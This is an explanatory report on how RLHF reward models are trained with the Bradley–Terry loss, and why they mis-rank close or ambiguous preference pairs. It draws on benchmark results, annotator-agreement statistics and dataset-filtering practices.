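# The reliability of reward models on ambiguous and mis-ranked preference pairs

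## How a reward model learns to rank two responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how good the response is. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person chose between two responses to the same prompt. They then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022, and developers have used versions of it for many later assistants.

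In the last step, the policy learns from the reward model's scores rather than from new human judgements, so it can also learn the errors in those scores. Ambiguous and mis-ranked pairs make such errors likely. In an ambiguous pair, the responses are so close in quality that competent people disagree about which is better. In a mis-ranked pair, the recorded choice puts the worse response first. It helps to distinguish the recorded choice, the reward model's ranking and the actual difference in quality, since each can differ from the other two.

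Developers now use both learned reward models and automatic checks. Where a program can verify an answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, they commonly reward the policy for passing the check. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as now mainly a method for open-ended conversation, and its experiments suggest why developers still use it there. Training a 4-billion-parameter model against a checker alone left its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, at about 35% at best, while training the same model on chat prompts against a reward model brought it to 61%. Amazon's eight-stage training recipe divides the two methods in the same way. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a learned reward model only in the last stage, partly because a policy can exploit such a reward more easily than a hard check.

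### From two responses to a recorded choice

The pipeline starts from a language model that developers have trained to predict text and then fine-tuned on example answers, so it can already follow instructions. Further examples would be expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), points out that a person can often judge between two candidate responses without being able to write the ideal one.

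Developers sample two responses to a prompt, preferably from the model they are training or a closely related one, and an annotator chooses between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's online textbook, describes the usual rating scales. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and therefore forces a choice. In that work and others, the developers then reduced the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model, so a strong preference for A was recorded the same way as a slight one.

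A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is only better than the one it was compared with, and that both may be wrong. He also reproduces two responses that ChatGPT once asked him to compare, which hardly differ in content. Such a pair still gets a label if the annotator chooses one of the responses.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

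Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the output layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The training data contain only choices between responses, not correct values of r(x, y), so developers need a further assumption to connect choices to scores.

The standard assumption comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the probability that a person prefers response y1 to response y2 depend only on the difference between their rewards:

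P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large difference gives near certainty. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, or, what comes to the same thing, the scores that minimise the average over all pairs of the negative log-likelihood:

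loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. The training loss is exactly that of an ordinary logistic regression when only the last layer is trained. The rest of the network then supplies a fixed list of features for each response (4,096 in a model like LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of those features. The inputs to the regression are the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. In practice, developers train the whole network, so the features change too.

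The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer instead of scoring it on its own. The developers still trained this model on preference pairs, with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one above.

Since the loss depends only on score differences, the level of the scores is arbitrary. Zhao proves this by adding to every score a quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt. This quantity cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so every predicted probability stays the same and no amount of preference data can determine c(x). A score of 5 therefore does not mean that a response is good, and scores for different prompts have no common zero.

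Differences in reward scores are meaningful only between responses to the same prompt. Chang and colleagues ran one open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, over several public preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the chosen responses averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41, a difference of about 4.2 points. In Arena Human Preference, the averages were 17.06 and 12.08, a difference of about 5.0 points. The rejected Arena responses scored about 16 points higher than the chosen HH-RLHF responses, but this is not evidence that they were better, because the two datasets contain different prompts.

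Within a prompt, the difference between two responses' scores estimates the log-odds that a human would choose one over the other. Suppose many annotators judge one pair and three quarters of them choose A. The average loss over their votes is lowest when the score of A exceeds that of B by log 3, or about 1.1, since σ(1.1) is roughly 0.75. A large difference therefore means that the choice is predictable, but not necessarily that one response is much better. Two responses that differ by one glaring misspelling could get very different scores if every annotator noticed it.

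The Bradley–Terry model is also a simplification, as both theoretical works note. It reduces everything an annotator might value to one number. In its basic form, it also assumes that all annotators have the same preferences, so it treats both disagreement between annotators and individual mistakes as chance.

### Margin, decision boundary and pairwise accuracy

The loss is computed from the margin of a preference pair, which is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The margin is positive when the model's ranking agrees with the label and negative when it contradicts the label. The absolute value of the margin is the distance between the two scores. It doesn't depend on the label, so it can be computed even for a pair that no human has judged.

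The decision boundary is the set of pairs with margin zero, where the reward model scores both responses equally and so does not rank one above the other. Rankings near the boundary are fragile because a small change in either score can reverse them. The table gives the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the recorded choice at several margins, and the resulting loss (using natural logarithms, as throughout this report).

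| Margin | Implied probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

A margin of 0.1 ranks one response only slightly above the other. If the probabilities are right, annotators would have chosen the lower-scored response in about 47 or 48 of every hundred pairs with that margin.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual summary of a reward model's quality, is the share of held-out test pairs on which the margin is positive. It ignores the size of the margin, so a pair with margin 0.1 counts as a full success and a pair with margin −0.1 as a full failure, although the scores in the two cases are almost the same. It also treats every label as correct. If an annotator picked the worse response and the reward model ranks the better one first, the test counts this as a mistake by the model. Zhao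 therefore argues that a reward model should also be calibrated, meaning that responses it gives a 70% chance of winning should win about 70% of their comparisons, and that it should be judged by the behaviour of the policy trained with it.

An example with invented scores shows how the loss is calculated from an annotator's label. The prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" Response A explains that yeast ferments sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps. Response B says that yeast makes the dough grow. The annotator picks A. A half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 0.9, a margin of 0.5. The implied probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. The next training step raises A's score relative to B's. If the scores become 1.6 and 0.8, the margin is 0.8, the probability 0.69 and the loss 0.37.

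Now suppose that the annotator was tired and clicked on B by mistake. The scores are the same, but B is now the chosen response, so the margin is −0.5, the probability 0.38 and the loss 0.97. Training on this pair raises B's score relative to A's. The loss is calculated the same way for a slip as for a considered judgement, and here the mistaken label produces a larger loss than the correct one.

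### From scores to a trained policy

Once the reward model is ready, the developers turn to the policy. The obvious aim would be the highest possible average score. Liu and colleagues explain why this is risky: the policy may drift far from the responses on which the reward model was trained, into regions where high scores no longer go with quality. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

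average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

The reference policy is normally the fine-tuned model that this stage started from. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Some developers omit the penalty. Yin and colleagues, for example, set β to zero in their experiments.

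Several methods put the scores to use, and their names recur throughout the literature on reward-model error.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes a response more probable if it scored higher than a second network predicted. It clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that no single update changes the policy much.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Chang and colleagues used for their RLHF stage, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the scores of the rest of the group. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore has no effect, just as it has none when the reward model is trained.

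Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes n responses, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

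r(x, y) = β log [policy probability of y / reference probability of y] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The prompt term cancels in any comparison between two responses, as c(x) did above. The remaining term, β times the log of the probability ratio, is DPO's implicit reward, which DPO puts into the same Bradley–Terry loss. A DPO-trained policy therefore has its own margins, decision boundary and pairwise accuracy. Its margins measure change from the reference policy, as Zhao points out, so a positive margin means that training has shifted the odds towards the chosen response. If the reference policy strongly favoured the rejected response, the trained policy may still be more likely to write it.

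## What it means for a ranking to be unreliable near the boundary

Rankings near the decision boundary are fragile, but responses with close scores are not necessarily close in quality. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. A short wrong answer is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". A longer wrong answer repeats the mistake and adds a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48, the short wrong answer 4.47 and the long wrong answer 4.66.

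The reward model scored the correct answer 0.01 above one wrong answer and 0.18 below the other, although anyone who knows the physics would choose it over both. A margin near zero can therefore mean that two responses are similar in quality, or that the model fails to detect a difference that matters.

### Ties, variance and bias

The true gap between two responses is their difference in quality under the standard that developers want the reward model to learn. Nobody can observe it directly. On the scale of the reward scores, though, one can write

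score of A − score of B = true gap + bias + noise.

When the true gap between two responses is near zero, annotators' labels resemble coin flips. More labels give a better estimate of the gap, but annotators will still disagree.

An even split of votes can also conceal strong preferences on both sides. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use an older model, due to Louis Thurstone, in which the value of each response varies around a mean r with a variance v:

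P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r of A − r of B) / √(v of A + v of B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the means differ by 0.2 and the square root is 0.5, 66% of people prefer A. The share is the same if the means differ by 2 and the square root is 5, although opinions then vary ten times as widely. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so pairwise choices cannot determine the scale. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate variance for each response. It can represent disagreement only as a smaller margin, so it treats a pair that divides people much like a pair that leaves them indifferent.

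The fitted scores are also noisy because developers train on a finite sample of labels, and a different sample from the same annotators would have given somewhat different scores. Random choices in training, such as the order of the pairs, add more noise.

Bias is a systematic error, such as a tendency to score long or neatly formatted responses too highly. It moves the decision boundary. If extra length alone adds 0.3 points to a response's score, the model scores two responses equally when the shorter one is better by 0.3 points.

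The chance of a ranking error follows from the equation above. Suppose that A is the better response, that there is no bias, and that the noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. The model puts B first when the noise is negative and larger in size than the true gap. The probability of this is

P(ranking error) = Φ(−|true gap| / s).

The absolute value covers the case where B is better. If a bias of size b favours the worse response, |true gap| − b replaces |true gap|. The table compares these errors with the chance that a single label favours the worse response under Bradley–Terry.

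| True gap | Label favours worse response | Ranking error, s = 0.5, no bias | Ranking error, s = 0.5, bias 0.3 | Ranking error, s = 0.1, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 42% | 66% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 16% | 34% | 2% |
| 1 | 27% | 2% | 8% | under 0.1% |

The last column shows what would happen if developers trained 25 reward models with independent errors and averaged their scores. Averaging divides the standard deviation by √25, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1. Errors become rare for the two wider gaps but almost certain for the gap of 0.1, because the bias is larger than that gap and too little noise remains to produce the right ranking by luck.

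Repeated training therefore reveals variance but not a bias that all the runs share. The spread of the scores across runs gives an estimate of s, but the bias adds the same amount in every run, so it drops out of any comparison between them. Averaging the margin over several runs, which gives the measure called preference strength, reduces the noise but keeps the bias. Runs that differ only in their random seed also share their training labels, so comparing them doesn't show the variance that comes from the sampling of those labels. To measure it, developers have to collect new labels or resample the old ones.

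The formula starts from the true gap, but a developer sees only the score difference. Inferring the true gap from the score difference requires an assumption about how common gaps of each size are. If true gaps are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1, and s is 0.5 with no bias, then the ranking is wrong for 43% of pairs with a score difference of 0.1, 19% at 0.5 and 4% at 1. The last two figures are slightly higher than the error rates for true gaps of the same size, because noise has inflated some of the larger score differences.

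Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, measured how often random noise reversed a reward model's rankings. The model scores images for a text prompt and adds random noise to each image before scoring it. They scored 1,000 preference pairs ten times each, with fresh noise each time, and counted how often a pair's ranking differed from its more frequent one. The rate averaged 2.3% at their default noise level and ranged from 0.3% to 6.3% across the levels they tried. At the default level, the average margin between the two images' scores was 0.93, and a single image's score typically varied by about 0.15. Noise would almost never reverse a pair with the average margin, so the reversals probably came from much closer pairs.

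The experiment shows only that the scores are repeatable, although Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that they are reliable. On the full test set these pairs came from, the same model's rankings differed from 25% of the labels at the same noise level. Fresh noise in the images can explain only a small part of that disagreement. The rest must come from the labels, variance in training or bias, and rescoring pairs with one trained model cannot reveal any of these.

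Some biases have a known source in the training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies models that score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In PRM800K, a widely used set of step-by-step mathematical solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this imbalance encourages models to accept plausible but incorrect steps. Training with a new random seed would not change the imbalance. Qwen-PRM-7B, a leading model, accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of incorrect ones. GenPRM-7B showed the opposite pattern in the same comparison, accepting 52% of correct steps and rejecting 74% of incorrect ones.

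Generous scoring does not by itself damage a ranking. Adding the same amount to every candidate step's score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, as does adding a constant that depends only on the prompt. The decision boundary moves only if flawed steps gain more than sound ones.

### Calibration by margin

To check whether a reward model is calibrated near the boundary, developers can sort test pairs into bins by the absolute difference between the two scores. In each bin, they compute how often annotators chose the higher-scored response and compare that share with the average of σ(|score difference|). In a narrow bin around 1, annotators should agree with the model on about 73% of pairs. The model is overconfident there if they agree on only 60%, and underconfident if they agree on 85%.

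The bins have to use the absolute score difference because the margin already depends on the label, so every pair with a positive margin counts as correct by definition. The bins closest to zero also need many pairs. With 1,600 pairs, the standard error of the measured share is about 1.25 percentage points, so the 52.5% agreement expected at a score difference of 0.1 is only two standard errors above 50%.

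If two responses are equally good and annotators split evenly, a reward model is right to give them equal scores, which imply a 50% probability that either is preferred. Its ranking may change if it is retrained with a different random seed, but neither response is better. But near-equal scores are a failure for the two short answers about Schrödinger's cat, because informed people would agree on which one is correct.

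Calibration by bin cannot distinguish real ties from clear pairs that the model ranks no better than chance, because annotators agree with the model about half the time in both cases. Collecting several independent votes on each pair would show the difference, since annotators split on ties and agree on clear pairs. Calibration also depends on the annotators' preferences. If they favour long answers, a reward model that favours length to the same degree will still appear well calibrated.

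Published measurements of accuracy against margin are hard to find, but Agrawal and colleagues provide one from a simulation. They trained two identical networks on the same matched pairs of correct and incorrect steps. One learned to classify each step separately, and the other learned to compare the steps in each pair using the Bradley–Terry loss. They plotted pairwise accuracy for absolute margins from 0 to 0.5. As the margin approached zero, the Bradley–Terry network stayed much more accurate than the classifier.

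This evidence concerns two training losses and is a weak guide to how often deployed reward models err. Higher accuracy near a margin of zero also doesn't mean better calibration. If a model is right on well over half of the pairs that it scores almost equally, its small margins understate how reliable its rankings are. In PRISM, Agrawal and colleagues' proposed training method, scores lie between 0 and 1 and the loss passes their difference through the logistic function. Read as a probability, the largest possible margin implies only a 73% preference, even for an obvious error. The scores alone may not give usable probabilities, so developers have to measure the accuracy in each bin.

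### Three readings of a negative margin

When the reward model contradicts the annotator, the label may be wrong, as when a tired annotator clicks on the worse answer about bread dough. The model's ranking may also be wrong. If an annotator had preferred the correct answer about Schrödinger's cat to the long wrong one, the label would have been right, but the margin would have been −0.18. The pair may also have no settled answer because the two replies suit different readers equally well. In that case, the label records one person's choice, and neither the label nor the ranking is a mistake.

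The size of the margin does not show which of these readings is correct. Even a perfect reward model will contradict many labels. Under Bradley–Terry, when the true gap between two responses is 0.5, the label goes against the better one with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. In 1,000 such pairs, a model with exactly correct scores would have about 380 negative margins. These labels need not be annotator errors, because Bradley–Terry treats this variation as an ordinary part of how people choose.

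To call a label or ranking wrong, we need a reference judgment to compare it with. This may come from a majority vote, an expert, a stronger model or, in a simulation, a known true reward. Reference judgments can also be wrong. If five annotators vote independently on a pair with a true reward gap of 0.5, the majority still picks the worse response about 28% of the time. Unit tests for code are much more reliable, but most open-ended requests have nothing comparable.

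By the same arithmetic, pairwise accuracy understates how much models differ in ranking errors on close pairs. On pairs with a true gap of 0.5, a perfect model would agree with 62% of new labels. A model with s = 0.5 and no bias ranks 16% of these pairs wrongly but would still agree with 58% of the labels (0.84 × 0.62 + 0.16 × 0.38). The two models differ by 16 percentage points in ranking errors but only 4 in measured accuracy, because 38% of the labels favour the worse response and a wrong ranking agrees with those labels.

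PRISM discards training pairs with negative margins, where the current model scores the incorrect step higher, because Agrawal and colleagues consider most of them too hard to learn from reliably. This is plausible in mathematics, where a step is usually either correct or incorrect. But many of PRISM's pairs are labelled by a rule that takes a later step from the same solution and marks it as an incorrect continuation at the current point, even if it is mathematically valid. Some of these steps could be acceptable shortcuts, and a negative margin would then be a reason to doubt the label. In open-ended conversation, discarding pairs with negative margins would remove pairs the model misjudged, pairs the annotator mislabelled and unsettled pairs alike.

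### How benchmarks test close pairs

*RM-Bench* avoids much of this uncertainty by using pairs in which the correct response is known. For the chat, mathematics and code prompts, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the correct response and the flawed one. Human annotators checked the facts in the chat responses, and the researchers checked the code with unit tests and the mathematics against known solutions. The safety prompts are less suited to testing subtle differences, because many of them pair a refusal with a harmful reply from a different model.

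Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every flawed one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy covers the three where the correct response is more elaborate, Normal accuracy the three where the styles match, and Hard accuracy the three where the flawed response is more elaborate. The table combines 2024 results with figures for newer models that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces.

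| Model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B (2024 results) | 63.8 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024 results) | 64.8 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024 results) | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

In 2024, the model with the best average scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on Hard comparisons, with 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Noise cannot explain scores below chance, and style was moving the boundary far enough that the model ranked the wrong answer first.

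Tulu and SOLAR have nearly the same average and Normal accuracy but opposite biases. Tulu does badly when the flawed response is more elaborate, and SOLAR does worst when the correct one is. The newer Skywork models differ mainly on Hard comparisons, where the 8-billion-parameter version is 15.3 points ahead of the 0.6-billion version, compared with 1.6 points on Easy ones.

*Patterning in Practice* describes an experiment that used a debiasing method called patterning to reduce such a bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% on Hard pairs, fell from 87.6% to 82.0% on Easy pairs and barely changed on Normal pairs, from 70.6% to 71.2%. This is roughly what the error formula predicts if b shrinks while the true gap and s stay the same. If all pairs have the same gap and style bonus, accuracy should be Φ((gap + b)/s) on Easy, Φ(gap/s) on Normal and Φ((gap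 − b)/s) on Hard. Fitting b to the Easy and Hard figures gives a bias of about 0.67 times s before patterning and 0.43 times s after it. The fit is crude because real pairs have different gaps. The overall average rose by only 1.7 points, so it gives little indication of the larger changes on Easy and Hard pairs.

*RM-Bench* checks whether a reward model separates responses that differ in quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on responses that are equally good. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model's result on the subset depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers.

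Suppose, with invented scores, that a model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, violet 4.1 and brown 3.0. The correct colours differ by at most 0.9, and the lowest of them beats brown by 1.1, so the model meets both conditions. If red scored 7.0, the correct colours would still come first, but they would differ by up to 2.9, so the model would fail the second condition. Malik and colleagues include this condition because in RLHF a wide spread among correct answers would reward the policy for giving less varied answers, and that signal should be weaker than the signal for being correct.

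Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average in a table of 21 leading models, at 84.1, but its Ties score of 81.2 is only the tenth best. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b has the highest Ties score, at 90.6. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B and the older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B have almost equal averages, 75.5 and 75.8, but score 67.4 and 82.6 on Ties. Ties has only 102 prompts, so a difference of a few points means little, but the 15-point gap between these two models is less likely to be due to chance.

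A single accuracy figure can thus hide where the errors fall. Suppose four fifths of a test set are obvious pairs and the rest are close pairs. A model that ranks 99% of the obvious pairs and 55% of the close pairs correctly has an overall accuracy of about 90%. Both benchmarks remain in use, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), but recent comparisons often give only the averages. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.8 on RM-Bench. Since the average weights the three difficulty levels equally, the model's Hard accuracy must be at least 78%, well above the results of 2024, but the average does not show how far Hard accuracy still trails Easy accuracy. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits the Ties subset from RewardBench 2 because it does not fit the evaluation method, so its average does not measure how the tested models treat equally good answers.

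## Where ambiguous and mis-ranked pairs come from

Doubt about a preference pair can arise when developers sample the responses, when annotators compare them, or when developers reduce the comparisons to a stored label. The remedy depends on the stage. A second annotator can usually correct a misclick, but adding annotators can't identify a better response when the two are equally good.

### Responses that are hard to tell apart

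According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, one reason to sample both responses from the model in training or a closely related model is that preference data seem to work better in RLHF when they match the model's own writing patterns. But two samples from one model share its knowledge and habits, and often its mistakes. Both may answer an easy question correctly or a hard one incorrectly, leaving the annotator to choose by wording or layout.

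Developers can widen the gap between the two responses in a pair by using different models to write them. NVIDIA did this after its first HelpSteer dataset, in which one 43-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) always paired responses from different sources, which included several generations of NVIDIA's models, Mixtral and human writers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew on 17 models and used two of them for each prompt.

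HelpSteer3 records overall preferences on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means the two responses are about equally good. Preferences for general, scientific and coding prompts cluster near −2 and 2, but those for multilingual prompts cluster near 0. Wang, Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations. The multilingual annotators came from a different company and gave cautious judgements more often. The multilingual prompts also came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations and may have been easier, which would make the models' answers differ less. Labels near 0 can therefore result from similar responses or from the way annotators use the scale.

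### From a judgement to a choice

HelpSteer3 annotators could rate one response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or reject both as invalid. They could not record a tie, and neither could the annotators in Anthropic's early work. If annotators who see no difference choose at random, about half pick each response, and their labels look the same as those from annotators who noticed a small but real difference.

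Other labels are mistakes. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) name fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise among the causes. Lambert adds that in a typical six-week contract with a data vendor, developers can expect to throw out more of the early batches because the two sides are still working out the instructions.

An annotator who doesn't check the facts can easily prefer a fluent false answer, especially outside their field. The HelpSteer2 annotators had no programming expertise, so Wang, Dong and colleagues filtered out prompts that contained code. For HelpSteer3, Wang, Zeng and colleagues required annotators to have software engineering work experience for the coding prompts and a relevant degree for the scientific ones. They encouraged annotators to check claims online and forbade them to use language models.

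Length and tone can also sway an annotator's choice. Lambert lists known biases in preference data toward long or heavily formatted answers and toward flattery, as well as prefix bias, where the opening of a response has too much influence on the choice. Careful collection seems to weaken some of these biases. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness rating was only 0.08, compared with 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a follow-up, annotators also explained their preferences in writing. Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy. But the guidelines had told annotators to concentrate on substance, and people may not notice or admit that a confident tone influenced them.

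A low average correlation can also hide strong, opposing preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotations behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They selected pairs on which annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each disagreement. The table gives the main causes.

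| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals that differ in manner | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. If half the annotators want a full explanation and the other half a short one, length will hardly correlate with the average rating, even though it determines many individual choices.

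Rubrics, the written instructions for judging responses, often don't specify how to weigh aims such as helpfulness and caution against each other. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. The first response rejects physical discipline, and the second describes some methods. An annotator who puts helpfulness first will probably choose the second response, while one who puts caution first will choose the first. Both have followed the rubric unless it ranks the two aims.

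### Agreement before and after filtering

People often disagree about which of two responses is better. In Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, the company's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, from the same year, reported 72.6 ± 1.5% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

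These figures are compatible with different shares of wrong labels. OpenAI's figure implies disagreement on 27.4% of comparisons, which either of two hypothetical datasets would produce. In the first, every pair has a clearly better response and each annotator independently picks the worse one 16.4% of the time, so two annotators disagree on 2 × 0.164 × 0.836, or 27.4%, of pairs. In the second, 54.8% of pairs are exact ties, which annotators settle at random, and everyone agrees on the rest. Two annotators then disagree on half of the ties, which is also 27.4% of all pairs. About one label in six is mis-ranked in the first dataset, but none are in the second, because the disputed pairs have no worse response.

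Newer datasets collect several annotations for each pair, and their developers usually report agreement as Cohen's κ. This statistic is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The quadratically weighted version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so opposite verdicts of "much better" lower κ far more than opposite verdicts of "slightly better".

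| Dataset | What annotators judged | Stage | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Preference between two responses | Individual annotations | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Difference between two overall ratings | Individual annotations | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of one response | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of one response | After clearer guidelines and quality control | 0.706 |
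| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of one response | Final dataset | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Preference between two responses | Final dataset | 0.890 |

The first two values come from Zhang and colleagues and the others from the two NVIDIA teams. They aren't fully comparable, since a difference between two ratings contains the errors of both. But much of the contrast comes from which ratings were kept. Wang, Dong and colleagues started with three annotators per response and added two more when the first three disagreed strongly. They kept the three closest ratings, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and then dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining ratings differed by more than two points. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations. Some of the gain in κ came from better instructions, for instance on how to rate helpfulness when a request is unclear,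 but removing dissenting ratings also necessarily raises κ.

The individual annotations show how much disagreement a dataset can lose through filtering. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The rule for combining votes can also hide disagreement. For HelpSteer3, Wang, Zeng and colleagues keep the three annotations that agree most, average them and round to the nearest whole number. Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The rule keeps the first three votes, whose average of −1.67 rounds to −2. The pair is then labelled as a firm preference for the first response, although two of the five annotators preferred the second and one of them called it much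 better. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. The team publishes such pairs as ties but leaves them out of reward-model training. Training can therefore exclude a pair with mild disagreement and include one that divided annotators sharply. A simple majority vote would label the first response as better in both pairs, and neither label would show the disagreement.

### Labels from AI judges

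Many teams save money by having a language model choose between the responses. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets from 2023. Developers also use AI judges to revise existing labels, as Skywork did for its Reward-V2 models. According to Lambert, a common way to turn UltraFeedback's ratings into preference pairs is to match the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. This method doesn't require a minimum difference in rating, so some of the pairs will be close.

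An AI judge doesn't make errors from fatigue, but it tends to repeat the errors it does make. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and that it favours its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Newer judges are much stronger than GPT-4, so that score is out of date, but repeated errors are harder to avoid. If a judge prefers long answers, it will prefer them in thousands of similar pairs, and asking it again will mostly produce the same labels. The differing preferences of human annotators partly cancel out, while a single judge's bias affects the whole dataset. The judge's high consistency can also make the labels look better than they are.

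AI judges also obscure ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently pick a winner even when human annotators disagree. The judges tend to mark down responses that refuse an unsafe request or ask for clarification of an unclear one, although some people prefer such responses.

An AI judge can also mis-rank pairs. GPT-4 decided which response counted as correct for some of RewardBench's difficult chat prompts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues criticise this because it favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. A reward model that has learned GPT-4's mistakes can get credit for them on these prompts.

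### Error, difference or no preference at all

Researchers disagree about what a divided vote means. Pan and colleagues assume that each response has a true preference value and that a label that differs from it is noise. On this view, a pair is mis-ranked whenever its label reverses the true order, and developers should find such pairs and remove or correct them. The HelpSteer filters are based on the same logic, although Wang, Dong and colleagues accept that some differences between annotators are matters of taste.

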